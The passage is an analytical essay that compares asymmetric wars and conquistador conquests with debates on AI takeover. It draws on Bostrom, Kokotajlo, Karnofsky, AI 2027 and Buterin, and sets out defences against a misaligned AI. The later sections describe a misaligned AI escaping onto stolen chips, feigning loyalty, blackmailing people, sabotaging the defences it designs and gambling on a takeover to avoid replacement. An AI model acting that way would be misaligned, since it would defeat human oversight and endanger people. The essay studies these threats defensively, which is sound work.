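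Russia kept fighting anyway. It was an autocracy with a huge supply of conscripts, and once the Crimean War ended in 1856 it could send many more of them south. The Murids' resolve also began to turn local people against them. *Murid War*, an encyclopedia article on the conflict, describes how late in the war the Murids burned the villages they still held in one valley and forced the inhabitants to retreat with them. In one place, people were so angry that they revolted and invited the Russians in. Shamil surrendered in 1859.

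Most of the people he had ruled stayed on their land after that and came to terms with Russian rule. The Circassians, further west, fought on until 1864. Most of them then left for the Ottoman Empire, and Slavic settlers took over their land, according to Henze (2012). Russian troops drove many of the Circassians out, and a great many died on the way. Both peoples had mountains, forests and decades of fighting experience. Sullivan's distinction fits the difference in their fates fairly well, because Russia would settle for obedience in the east but wanted the Circassians off the Black Sea coast.

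The Herero of South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled against German rule in January 1904. By August, many thousands had gathered with their families and cattle near the Waterberg plateau. The Germans attacked, and most of the Herero broke out east into the Omaheke desert. German troops then blocked the way back and kept them from the waterholes. In October the German commander, Lothar von Trotha, ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found in the colony and to drive away the women and children.

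The Nama, who lived further south, rose that same month and fought as guerrillas in small, mobile groups. At most a few thousand fighters tied down more than ten thousand German soldiers until 1907. Their tactics worked, but they still lost the war. The Germans put captured Nama in camps with the surviving Herero, and large numbers died there. Estimates vary, but perhaps 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama died. The Nama may have lost a smaller share of their people because they never gathered in one place, though the extermination order had also been aimed at the Herero first.

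Opposition in Germany grew, much as Mack's theory would predict. Berlin made von Trotha withdraw his order in December 1904, but most of the killing in the desert had already happened. Two years later the German parliament refused to approve more money for the war. The government called an election, campaigned on the colonies and won.

The Tamil Tigers, a more recent case, fought from 1983 for an independent state in the north and east of Sri Lanka, with help from Tamils living abroad. By the early 2000s they governed a large territory and had a navy and a few light aircraft. Then they lost their advantages one after another. Their eastern commander broke away in 2004 with thousands of fighters and later helped the government. The European Union and Canada banned them in 2006, which made it harder for them to raise money. The Sri Lankan navy found and sank the ships they used as floating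 arms depots, far out in the Indian Ocean.

The army had grown a lot, and it attacked from several directions at once. The Tigers chose to defend their territory like a regular army and lost it. By the spring of 2009 they held a few square kilometres of beach, where they kept a huge number of civilians and shot some who tried to leave. The army shelled the area heavily. A United Nations panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the final months. In May the army killed the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and the war ended.

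Foreign governments called for a ceasefire, but the Sri Lankan government ignored them. It was elected, and most voters supported the war. Unlike the French in Algeria, the government had no other country to withdraw to. It also wasn't trying to persuade the Tigers of anything.

In all three wars, hiding and determination helped the weaker side hold out longer. The Murids lasted almost thirty years and the Tigers twenty-six. Holding out is useful if the enemy may tire or a new ally may turn up. Neither happened in these wars, but none of these peoples could have known that in advance. But their enemies also used the time, to cut down forests, find the supply ships and bring in more troops.

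### What winning cost

Weak sides that won also suffered heavy losses. In 1995 the Vietnamese government estimated that 1.1 million fighters on its side and about two million civilians on both sides had died in the war. The United States lost 58,000 soldiers. Perhaps a million Afghans died and some five million fled the country during the war that the Soviet Union gave up in 1989, in which about 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. At least several hundred thousand Algerians died in the war with France, which lost about 25,000 soldiers.

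These movements could count such wars as victories because a nation can lose a large part of its people and recover. In a table of wins and losses, these wars look the same as victories in which almost nobody died. For anyone who cares mainly about how many people survive, Vietnam's victory and the Murids' defeat are closer than the table suggests.

### The wars since 2007

Arreguín-Toft, Mack and Sullivan had all published their theories by 2007, so later wars are a fairer test of them than the wars they had in mind when they wrote.

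| War | Strong side's aim | How the sides fought | Outside support for the weak side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, to 2009 | Destroy the Tamil Tigers | Army against army at the end | Money from abroad, increasingly cut off | Tigers destroyed |
| Afghanistan, to 2021 | Keep an allied government in power | Regular forces against guerrillas | Shelter in Pakistan | Taliban won |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Replace the government, then take territory | Army against army, plus bombing of cities and power plants | Very large | Ukraine independent but partly occupied in early 2026 |
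| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2023 | Take the territory | Army against army | Almost none | Azerbaijan won in a day |
| Gaza, 2023–2025 | Destroy Hamas, free hostages | Army and bombing against guerrillas in tunnels | From Iran, mostly before the war | Hamas badly weakened but still armed |
| Israel and Hezbollah, 2024 | Push Hezbollah back from the border | Intelligence, bombing and a ground attack against guerrillas | From Iran, through Syria | Leaders dead, group survived |
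| United States and the Houthis, 2025 | Stop attacks on ships | Bombing against hidden launchers | From Iran | Limited truce |

**Afghanistan** closely fits Sullivan's argument. In 2001 the United States wanted to remove the Taliban government, and with its Afghan allies it did so in about two months. It then wanted Afghans to accept and defend a new government, but failed to achieve this in twenty years. The Taliban's leaders sheltered in Pakistan, where American ground troops rarely followed. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and in August 2021 the Afghan army collapsed within about ten days.

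Mack's theory also fits the war in Afghanistan, except that there were few mass protests of the Vietnam kind, perhaps because the United States had no draft and lost about 2,400 soldiers in two decades. Most Americans seem to have stopped paying attention. Two presidents of different parties decided to leave because they no longer thought the war was worth it, so a strong side can give up a war when its public has lost interest as well as when its public is angry. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that the Taliban and their allies lost more than 50,000 fighters.

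The American campaign against the **Houthis**, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, was a small war with a narrow aim. The Houthis had fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the United States bombed hundreds of targets in Yemen, at a cost of more than a billion dollars. The Houthis kept many of their launchers underground or moved them around, and shot down several expensive American drones. Oman then arranged a truce in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships, but they kept firing at Israel and sank two merchant ships in July.

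The United States needed the Houthis to change their behaviour, and it got a change once it reduced its demand. Reducing the demand is roughly the approach that follows from Sechser's theory. Whether the strong side won depends on whether one judges the result by the original aim of safe passage for shipping in general.

**Ukraine** is a harder case for everybody. By Arreguín-Toft's formula, it was clearly an asymmetric war when Russia invaded in February 2022. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, gave Russia 900,000 active troops at the time and Ukraine 196,600. Russia had about 144 million people, and Ukraine about 41 million without Crimea:

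- population: 144 ÷ 41 = 3.5
- armed forces: 900,000 ÷ 196,600 = 4.6
- material power: 3.5 × 4.6 = about 16, or 8 after halving

Counting Crimea's people as Ukrainian lowers the ratio to about 7.5. The gap is wider under Beckley's formula, more than twenty to one before any halving, because Russia was richer per person as well as larger.

Russia set out to replace the government in Kyiv, a goal that force alone can achieve, and both sides fought mainly with regular armies. Sullivan and Arreguín-Toft would therefore both have expected Russia to win, and Arreguín-Toft would have expected it to win quickly. But Russia's columns retreated from Kyiv after five weeks. In February 2026, four years after the invasion, Russia held about a fifth of the country, and Ukraine still had its own government.

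Part of the explanation is that Russia didn't use most of its strength. It invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops, roughly as many as Ukraine's peacetime forces, and Ukraine then called up hundreds of thousands more. The formula therefore made the initial attack look much more lopsided than it was. Foreign help explains most of the rest. Western governments gave Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The weapons came through depots in Poland, which gave Ukraine a protected supply base, much as mountains do for guerrillas, because Russia would have risked a war with NATO by bombing them.

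The two sides also became less unequal. By early 2025 Ukraine had about 880,000 people under arms, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Russia had perhaps 1.3 million. By then the ratio, after halving, was only about three to one. Arreguín-Toft's rule excluding such wars might have kept this one off his list, but it is still encouraging for weaker sides that one survived long enough to stop being weak.

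A weaker defender can lose within days, as the Armenians of **Nagorno-Karabakh** did in 2023. They had governed themselves for three decades in this mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's borders. Azerbaijan retook much of the surrounding land in a six-week war in 2020, using drones to find and destroy Armenian tanks and artillery on open slopes. From December 2022 it blocked the only road to Armenia. It attacked on 19 September 2023, and the Armenian authorities gave up the next day. More than 100,000 people, nearly the entire population, fled to Armenia within about a week.

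The Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh had high ground and a great deal at stake, since they expected to lose their homes if they lost the war. But neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers intervened, and food had been short for months. The fighting ended so quickly that only about 400 soldiers and civilians died, which is below the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. A future version of Arreguín-Toft's list would therefore leave this war out, even though it was one of the most complete defeats of a weak side in recent decades.

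**Hezbollah**, the Lebanese armed movement, did not notice at first that it had lost its concealment. In 2006 it had fought Israel to something like a draw from bunkers and villages in southern Lebanon. By 2024 it had far more rockets, much the same terrain, and many experienced fighters. It knew that Israel could track mobile phones, so it had gone back to pagers. Israeli agents, working through front companies, had sold it thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. Israel set them off on 17 September 2024 and did the same with walkie-talkies the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000.

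Israel had also learned where Hezbollah's commanders met. Within two weeks it had killed most of the senior ones, including the leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in a bunker deep under Beirut. Deitchman's equations allow for this kind of collapse, but not for a weak side exposing itself by buying equipment it believes will keep it hidden.

Even so, Hezbollah survived. It accepted a ceasefire in November 2024, lost its main supply route when the Syrian government fell in December, and still refused to give up all its weapons. In March 2026 it fired at Israel again. Killing its leaders and finding its hiding places did enormous damage, but Hezbollah had tens of thousands of members, and enough of them were left to carry on.

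Hamas survived in **Gaza** under even worse conditions. After it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, Israel bombed Gaza and carried out ground operations there for two years. The strip is about 40 kilometres long, with no mountains and almost no way in or out. Hamas fighters hid in hundreds of kilometres of tunnels, which did not protect the people above. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas still had armed men on the streets, and Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinians dead.

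In 2026 the United States twice used force against governments much weaker than itself. On 3 January, American forces flew into Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York for trial. The raid took a few hours. Maduro's vice-president took over, and most of his government stayed in place. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran is big enough that, by Arreguín-Toft's formula, the two attackers together were slightly less than five times as strong, so the war just misses his definition of an asymmetric war. Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son to succeed him, and the Islamic Republic was still in power when a ceasefire began in April. Sullivan counts removing a government among the things force can achieve, but in the cases where it worked,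 such as Panama and Iraq, the strong side sent an army.

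## How AI researchers have used the history of conquest and defence, 2014 to 2026

Writers on AI have paid more attention to conquerors than to guerrillas. They want to know whether one AI could overpower everyone else, so they have looked for small groups that took over whole countries. The weaker side also won in these cases, but as the attacker rather than the defender.

### From Bostrom to the conquistadors

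The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In past technology races, the leading projects were often months or years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If an AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days, the leading project could complete that change before the next one had begun it. If the change took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side.

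Bostrom imagined that the winning AI would have "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky listed them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Such an AI could improve itself, hack software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan better than any human and invent cheap weapons that would beat human armies.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought a takeover might need much less than that. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, he described three small European forces that conquered large territories in the early sixteenth century.

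| Commander | Europeans | Opponents | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the siege | 80,000–200,000 local warriors, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | An army of about 40,000 at the first meeting | Inca factions, a civil war, an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Rich port cities and empires, some with more cannon | Local allies, better ships |

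Cortés landed in Mexico without permission from his superiors and destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. Kokotajlo says he had 13 horses and a few cannon, while Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook extract, lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. He was heading for Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people that ruled an empire of several million. The emperor received him, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.

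The city's people then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. The Spaniards sheltered with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned the next year leading a huge alliance. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about one percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan.

Pizarro reached the Inca empire during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting and ambushed him. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa felt safe because he had some forty thousand men nearby. They held back, possibly because the guns frightened them or they feared for his life. The Spaniards took a ransom in gold, killed him anyway and ruled through other Incas. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital.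 The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

Albuquerque wanted to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He took Goa and Malacca without help from disease, and his opponents had gunpowder, sometimes more of it than he did. But his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513.

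Kokotajlo didn't think weapons could explain all this. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them well and gone home. He credited the Europeans with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had no such experience and badly misjudged what the visitors might do.

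He concluded that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer a large region, even when it at first knows little about the region and its own members are fighting each other. An AI might therefore take over without inventing miraculous weapons. He accepted that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggested that superior intelligence might make up for this.

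That last step needs more support than he gives it. Cortés knew about things the Aztec emperor's advisers had never encountered, but he wasn't obviously cleverer than they were. The conquests show how great an advantage experience can be, and they are evidence about intelligence only if intelligence can replace experience.

### What historians make of the conquests

In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said his only sources had been Wikipedia articles, and he invited predictions before starting on a 1,400-page history.

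Readers objected that the first post had neglected disease. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains the argument that disease was important, though he also finds problems with that argument. Smallpox seems to have struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, a few months before the siege, and killed the king. His successor had little time to establish himself. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the Inca ruler before Pizarro attacked.

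The death toll of Mexico's 1520 smallpox epidemic is uncertain. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, Robert McCaa agrees with sceptics that half the population is too high an estimate, but he is confident that smallpox hit Mexico several times harder than Europe.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that it arrived after he had seized the emperor and then lost the city. The defenders still fought ferociously. This answer is reasonable for the siege but weaker for the decades afterwards, when repeated epidemics left fewer people to resist Spanish rule. Kokotajlo conceded that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region.

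Many historians would object to asking how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight recent books and called the question "misleading". The Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and found the Spaniards useful. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. Another, Matthew Restall, now regrets his phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances.

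If the historians are right, two large armies fought at Tenochtitlan, and by Kokotajlo's own figures they may have been about the same size. This undermines the most dramatic version of the story, in which a small force beat a large one, but still leaves him to explain how the smallest partner in the alliance ended up ruling everyone else. Kokotajlo imagined people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers. The historians' account of Mexico fits that warning better than it fits a war between people and robots.

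The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts the military explanation more generally. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argued that the innovations usually credited with Europe's rise were missing from its early expeditions overseas. A Times Higher Education review of his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, notes that European traders in Asia largely depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughals. European states did send large professional armies against the Ottomans, but they lost more often than they won. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) identify the artillery fortress as the one European military asset that worked everywhere. It helped small garrisons keep what they had taken, so even in the age of conquest some technology favoured an outnumbered defender.

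Kokotajlo also understated the conquistadors' failures, which he claimed were few. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, marched into the northern Andes in the 1530s, lost many of his people to the snow and found that another Spaniard had got there before him. A full list of expeditions would make conquest by a small force look possible but much less dependable.

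### Numbers against skill

Arreguín-Toft ranked the sides in a war by the size of their populations and armed forces. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably computing power, which limits how many copies of a system can run at once. A less capable aligned AI may still have plenty of computing power. Suppose a misaligned AI escapes and runs on a few thousand stolen chips, while trusted systems run on millions. The misaligned AI would be the weaker side by this measure, so a victory for the weaker side would be a disaster.

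The trusted systems would then be somewhat like the Aztecs, numerous but less skilled. The Spanish conquest and Israel's victory in 1967 both count against the hope that people draw from Vietnam, because in each case the side that won with fewer resources was the more capable one. We can't learn how often the less capable side survives by counting wars according to material power.

An attacking AI might be the one that fights like a guerrilla. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd worried about a world in which many AI systems can improve themselves and most of them obey their owners. One owner could tell an AI to hide, build factories underground if necessary, and keep improving itself until it found a workable plan of attack. Good network security wouldn't stop it, because it could avoid the networks.

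*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI which expects its developers to replace it within months may gamble on a takeover with a low chance of success rather than wait. It might also overestimate its own strength. The first misaligned AIs to attack could therefore be weaker than the people and systems they attack, which would give defenders some practice before they faced stronger ones.

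MacDonald's research on colonial wars complicates the lesson about skill. He argued that colonized peoples were often not badly armed. The Sikh army that Britain fought in the 1840s had excellent artillery. If Europeans won without much better weapons, their victories are poor evidence that the more capable side wins. However, according to the review in Times Higher Education, industry gave Europe a technological advantage between 1800 and 1950.

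Cortés's advantage in weapons may have been real but not enough without local allies. He used the Tlaxcalans' existing hatred of the Aztecs to win their support. The worry about AI is that a very persuasive system might recruit such allies itself.

Karnofsky's 2022 post focuses instead on how many AIs there could be. He supposed that the first AI able to do roughly any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, and that training it would cost far more than running it. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and buy more computers. To be safe from shutdown, they would need their own property, perhaps rented for them by human allies.

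In this scenario the AIs are no cleverer than people and win by outnumbering them. The record of asymmetric wars is more relevant here, since the two sides differ in size. If numbers can make up for a lack of superior intelligence, a large population of slightly less able aligned AIs might successfully defend against a smaller, cleverer one.

Karnofsky didn't expect a balance of power between many AIs to protect people, but he had assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs would coordinate against humanity. His scenario included no aligned AI that could counter the others.

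### Buterin and Kokotajlo on defence

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He thought it gave the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences hardly improved, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

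He estimated what such measures could do to an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, and rapid warnings that lead infected people to isolate might cut it to a third. Modest improvements to the immune system could reduce it by another factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so dividing that number by 18 would bring even measles down to one or less. Buterin's numbers are guesses, and the measures may overlap, since people already isolating gain less from clean air in offices. He also admitted that the measures wouldn't stop insect-sized drones or mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

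He didn't think the defence had to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Buterin acknowledged that he was also more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expected developers to use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it, which would leave attackers with little to exploit. His evidence included a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code, but he had asked a chatbot to compile the figures. To protect people from manipulation, he wanted everyone to have an AI on their own device that acted in their interests. Anyone facing a brilliant persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable.

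All this holds only if the misaligned AI does not control every police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not convinced people that they don't need defending.

Kokotajlo (2025) answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a careful rival with an aligned AI could block any particular attack, but he did not expect such a rival to exist. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, and nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone. He thought companies that took the trouble to align their systems would fall more than three months behind the rest. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was improving at its fastest, but he thought a six-month gap was probably too much.

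He also distinguished preventing a quick, total defeat from winning the war. France might protect its power grid and networks from hacking and still face a vast army of robots built in the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a six-month lag seemed fine because building factories and robot armies takes years, and the defenders could use that time. This delay helps the defenders if the attack needs new physical industry, but a six-month lead could be decisive if software and persuasion are enough.

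Abram Demski raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs are all on the same side, and they would design the defences. If a device threatened their plans, they could choose not to invent it or build a poor version.

This serious objection applies more to some defences than to others. Anyone can test whether an air filter catches particles without trusting its designer. Checking a million lines of security software, or an adviser that claims to be loyal, is much harder. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list promising defences and treating any good idea the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because an AI could run many impressive defence projects while leaving out the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether the omission was suspicious.

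Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against a program far better than you. You can predict that you'll lose without knowing which moves it will make. They also ask readers to imagine Aztecs seeing European ships for the first time, with no way of knowing what a gun could do. Defences against known attacks might then be useless, because the decisive attack would be one nobody had thought of.

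But chess players start with equal pieces. A good enough human player can beat a very strong program that starts without its queen. People and aligned AIs might begin with most of the computers, factories and weapons, and we can't infer from chess how large a head start they would need.

Buterin said that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo shared his worry about relying on a single dominant AI. They disagree mostly about whether anyone trustworthy will be close behind the leader.

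### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Together these figures give the ratio between leader and follower:

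2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4 ÷ 4) = 2

The leading system can therefore do jobs about twice as long. With the seven-month doubling time that Buterin used in 2025, the same lag would make them only about 1.5 times as long.

The ratio could grow quickly if AI began to speed up its own development. With a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's hopeful lag of three months gives a ratio of 1.7, and his worrying lag of six months gives 2.8. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lags would give ratios of 8 and 64.

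Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, and either kind could be misaligned. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so the most advanced system may be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

A twofold gap in the length of job that AI systems can manage isn't necessarily less serious than the five-to-one gap in material power that defines an asymmetric war, because the two ratios measure different things. Material power is based on numbers of people, so two armies of 10,000 make an army of 20,000, but two AI systems that can each manage an eight-hour job don't make one that can manage a sixteen-hour job.

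Even a twofold gap in task length can matter a little or a lot. Suppose that every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and that the leader completes sixteen-hour jobs half the time while the follower completes eight-hour jobs half the time. Their chances of success are then:

| Length of job | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

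On the longest job, the leader is sixteen times as likely to succeed and would need 16 attempts on average, compared with 256 for the follower. A follower with plenty of computing power could make that many attempts if each failure only wasted time, as when it searches its own software for bugs, but not if each failure gave the enemy a way in.

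## Whether strategy mismatch and concealment would protect a lagging AI

A lagging AI that does badly on long, difficult tasks should avoid contests decided by such tasks. Guerrillas avoided battles for a similar reason, and by Arreguín-Toft's count, weak sides won 63 percent of the wars in which the two sides used different strategies. Nobody seems to have applied his conditions for weak-side victory to AI in print, so the comparison rests partly on published work and partly on inference.

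### What an indirect defence would look like

Guerrillas avoid battle partly to wear down the enemy's will to fight. An aligned AI could also avoid battle, but a misaligned AI may never lose its will to fight. A mismatch in strategy might therefore only delay defeat, which helps only if the defenders can use the extra time.

The defenders would begin by avoiding contests of wits with the attacker. Suppose a message tells a dam's operators to open the gates because of a flood upstream. If they try to judge whether the message is genuine, they enter such a contest with an AI that may be able to fake both the chief engineer's voice and the river readings. If two people must go and look at the river before anyone opens a gate, skill at forgery matters much less. A mechanical stop that limits how far the gate can open would help even if the AI fooled both of them. Long before any attack, an aligned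 AI could look for places that lack such safeguards, and people could check its suggestions.

Defenders would also keep offline backups, in many places, of the aligned AI and the software that essential services use. The weights of a large model, which are the numbers it learned in training, fit on a few hard drives. But running the model takes racks of specialised chips, so its backup is useful only if somebody still has those chips and the electricity to power them.

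Essential services should be able to run without a network. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three power companies. Staff drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within hours. They would have had more trouble with a modern grid without manual controls.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables all human ships except the few without networked technology. He thinks more secure software and hardware would make such isolation unnecessary. He may be right, but manual controls would still be a sensible precaution.

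The defenders also need to avoid depending on any one thing whose loss would defeat them, as France depended on Paris in 1870. Suppose ten towns run their own water supplies, and an attacker has a 20 percent chance of disabling any one of them. If the towns use different equipment, so that each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million. If they all use the same control software, the attacker could use one flaw to disable every supply at once, and the chance of losing all ten could be as high as 20 percent.

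Buterin worries about this kind of dependence in policing and defence, where governments might all rely on one supplier. He prefers measures that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central mass surveillance system and use it to attack.

Spreading things out has a limit, however. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that many layers of defence can still fail if the attacker needs to win in only one field. An AI that gained control of a weapon of mass destruction could threaten to use it unless people obeyed, and having ten separate water supplies would do little to counter that threat.

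### The conditions guerrillas needed

Avoiding battle worked best for guerrillas who had somewhere to hide and people willing to help them. It also helped if the enemy held back and was slow to change its methods.

An aligned AI could easily hide or do useful work, but it would struggle to do both at once. Hackers can't reach a copy on a drive in a vault, but a copy that helps to run hospitals needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which can reveal where it is. The largest data centres use as much power as a city and are easy to see from the air. If a lagging AI hid on a few scattered machines, it would have to run fewer copies or run them more slowly, which would put it even further behind. Guerrillas also lose strength when they scatter, but a group of ten can still ambush a patrol.

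An enemy might leave a hidden defender alone if finding it would take too many resources. *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2009) models a government deciding whether to attack a village from which insurgents threaten its civilians. Suppose the government needs at least 100 soldiers to take the village. If it sends slightly more than that, it wins but loses most of them. A larger force loses fewer soldiers, and a force of more than 125 loses fewer than 50. So if the insurgents would otherwise kill 50 civilians, the attack saves lives overall only if the government sends more than 125 soldiers.

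In this model, insurgents who do less harm give the government less reason to attack. An aligned AI could also lie low, but it wouldn't protect anyone if it never interfered with the attacker. A misaligned AI might also risk nothing by searching, in which case it would have reason to look for even a harmless backup.

Popular support initially looks more promising. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a defensive AI could have lawful access to money, workers and communication channels, public credibility, and help from the authorities. People can also do things that software can't, such as carry a drive across a border, restart a generator or unplug a machine.

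Villagers who fed guerrillas usually knew whom they were feeding, but people might not know which AI was on their side, because a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to pretend to be loyal. It could also hire people without telling them what the work was for, or blackmail them. Broad support would therefore help the aligned AI only if people could reliably recognise it.

A misaligned AI may have little reason to show restraint. Governments have held back because of law, public opinion or a wish to rule the survivors, and an AI might not care about any of these. It might spare people while it needed their work, but that protection would end once it no longer needed that work.

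Kaplan and colleagues found that insurgents have a strong incentive to hide among civilians if the government wants to avoid killing those civilians. An aligned AI might similarly run in data centres that the attacker wants to keep. That could discourage the attacker from bombing them, but it wouldn't protect the AI from hacking, since an attacker can delete a program without damaging the computer.

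Of the four conditions, the enemy's slowness to change its methods is the least likely to carry over to AI. Armies were slow because their equipment, training and officers suited another kind of war. A more capable AI could read the same histories as its opponents, notice that its attacks were missing their targets and try something else the same day. It could also test several plans in simulation before using one. Training might leave it with habits that are hard to change, but relying on a weakness that nobody has identified would be risky.

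A misaligned AI might know what to do and still be unable to do it. While it depended on secrecy, it couldn't suddenly buy a large share of the world's chips or move thousands of machines, because somebody would ask why. It would also need human labour until robots could replace electricians, builders and drivers, and people can work slowly, refuse orders or talk to the police.

Physical equipment could also hold back the more capable AI. Suppose it spent two years preparing to shut down hospitals through the electricity grid, and the hospitals then installed generators and manual controls. It might realise within minutes that the plan no longer worked, but if the alternative required a fleet of drones, it would have to build or steal one. Until then, its equipment would still suit the old plan, much as American armour in Vietnam had been built for a war in Europe.

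Defenders can exploit these limits only while they last. Better robots would reduce the need for human workers, and an AI that already ran a country's factories could replace its equipment faster. The AI would also no longer need secrecy once it was strong enough to fight openly.

### What could serve as terrain

Mountains helped guerrillas because climbing is hard for everybody, including soldiers with better weapons. Useful terrain for an aligned AI would likewise have to be hard for a more intelligent attacker to overcome. The best candidate is probably physical control of chips, electricity and networks. If a guard has to turn a key to reconnect a data centre's power, being ten times better at hacking doesn't help an attacker turn it. The attacker can still trick, bribe or threaten the guard, so its skill with people matters more than its skill with computers.

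The advantage of physical control can disappear without anyone noticing. If the building's owner installs a remote power switch, the attacker can hack it. Buterin wants people to be able to verify that critical hardware does what its makers claim, since a switch is useless if someone else controls its chip. Switching off a data centre could also shut down the aligned AI or a service that people need to survive. Physical control is therefore most useful when defenders can isolate small parts of a system and know in advance what each part does.

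Inside knowledge is a less durable advantage. Defenders start out knowing how their networks fit together, which machines matter and what normal activity looks like, and they have the source code and years of records. But an intruder can learn much of this by watching, and a more capable one will learn it faster. A misaligned AI that helped write the software may already know the system better than the staff do.

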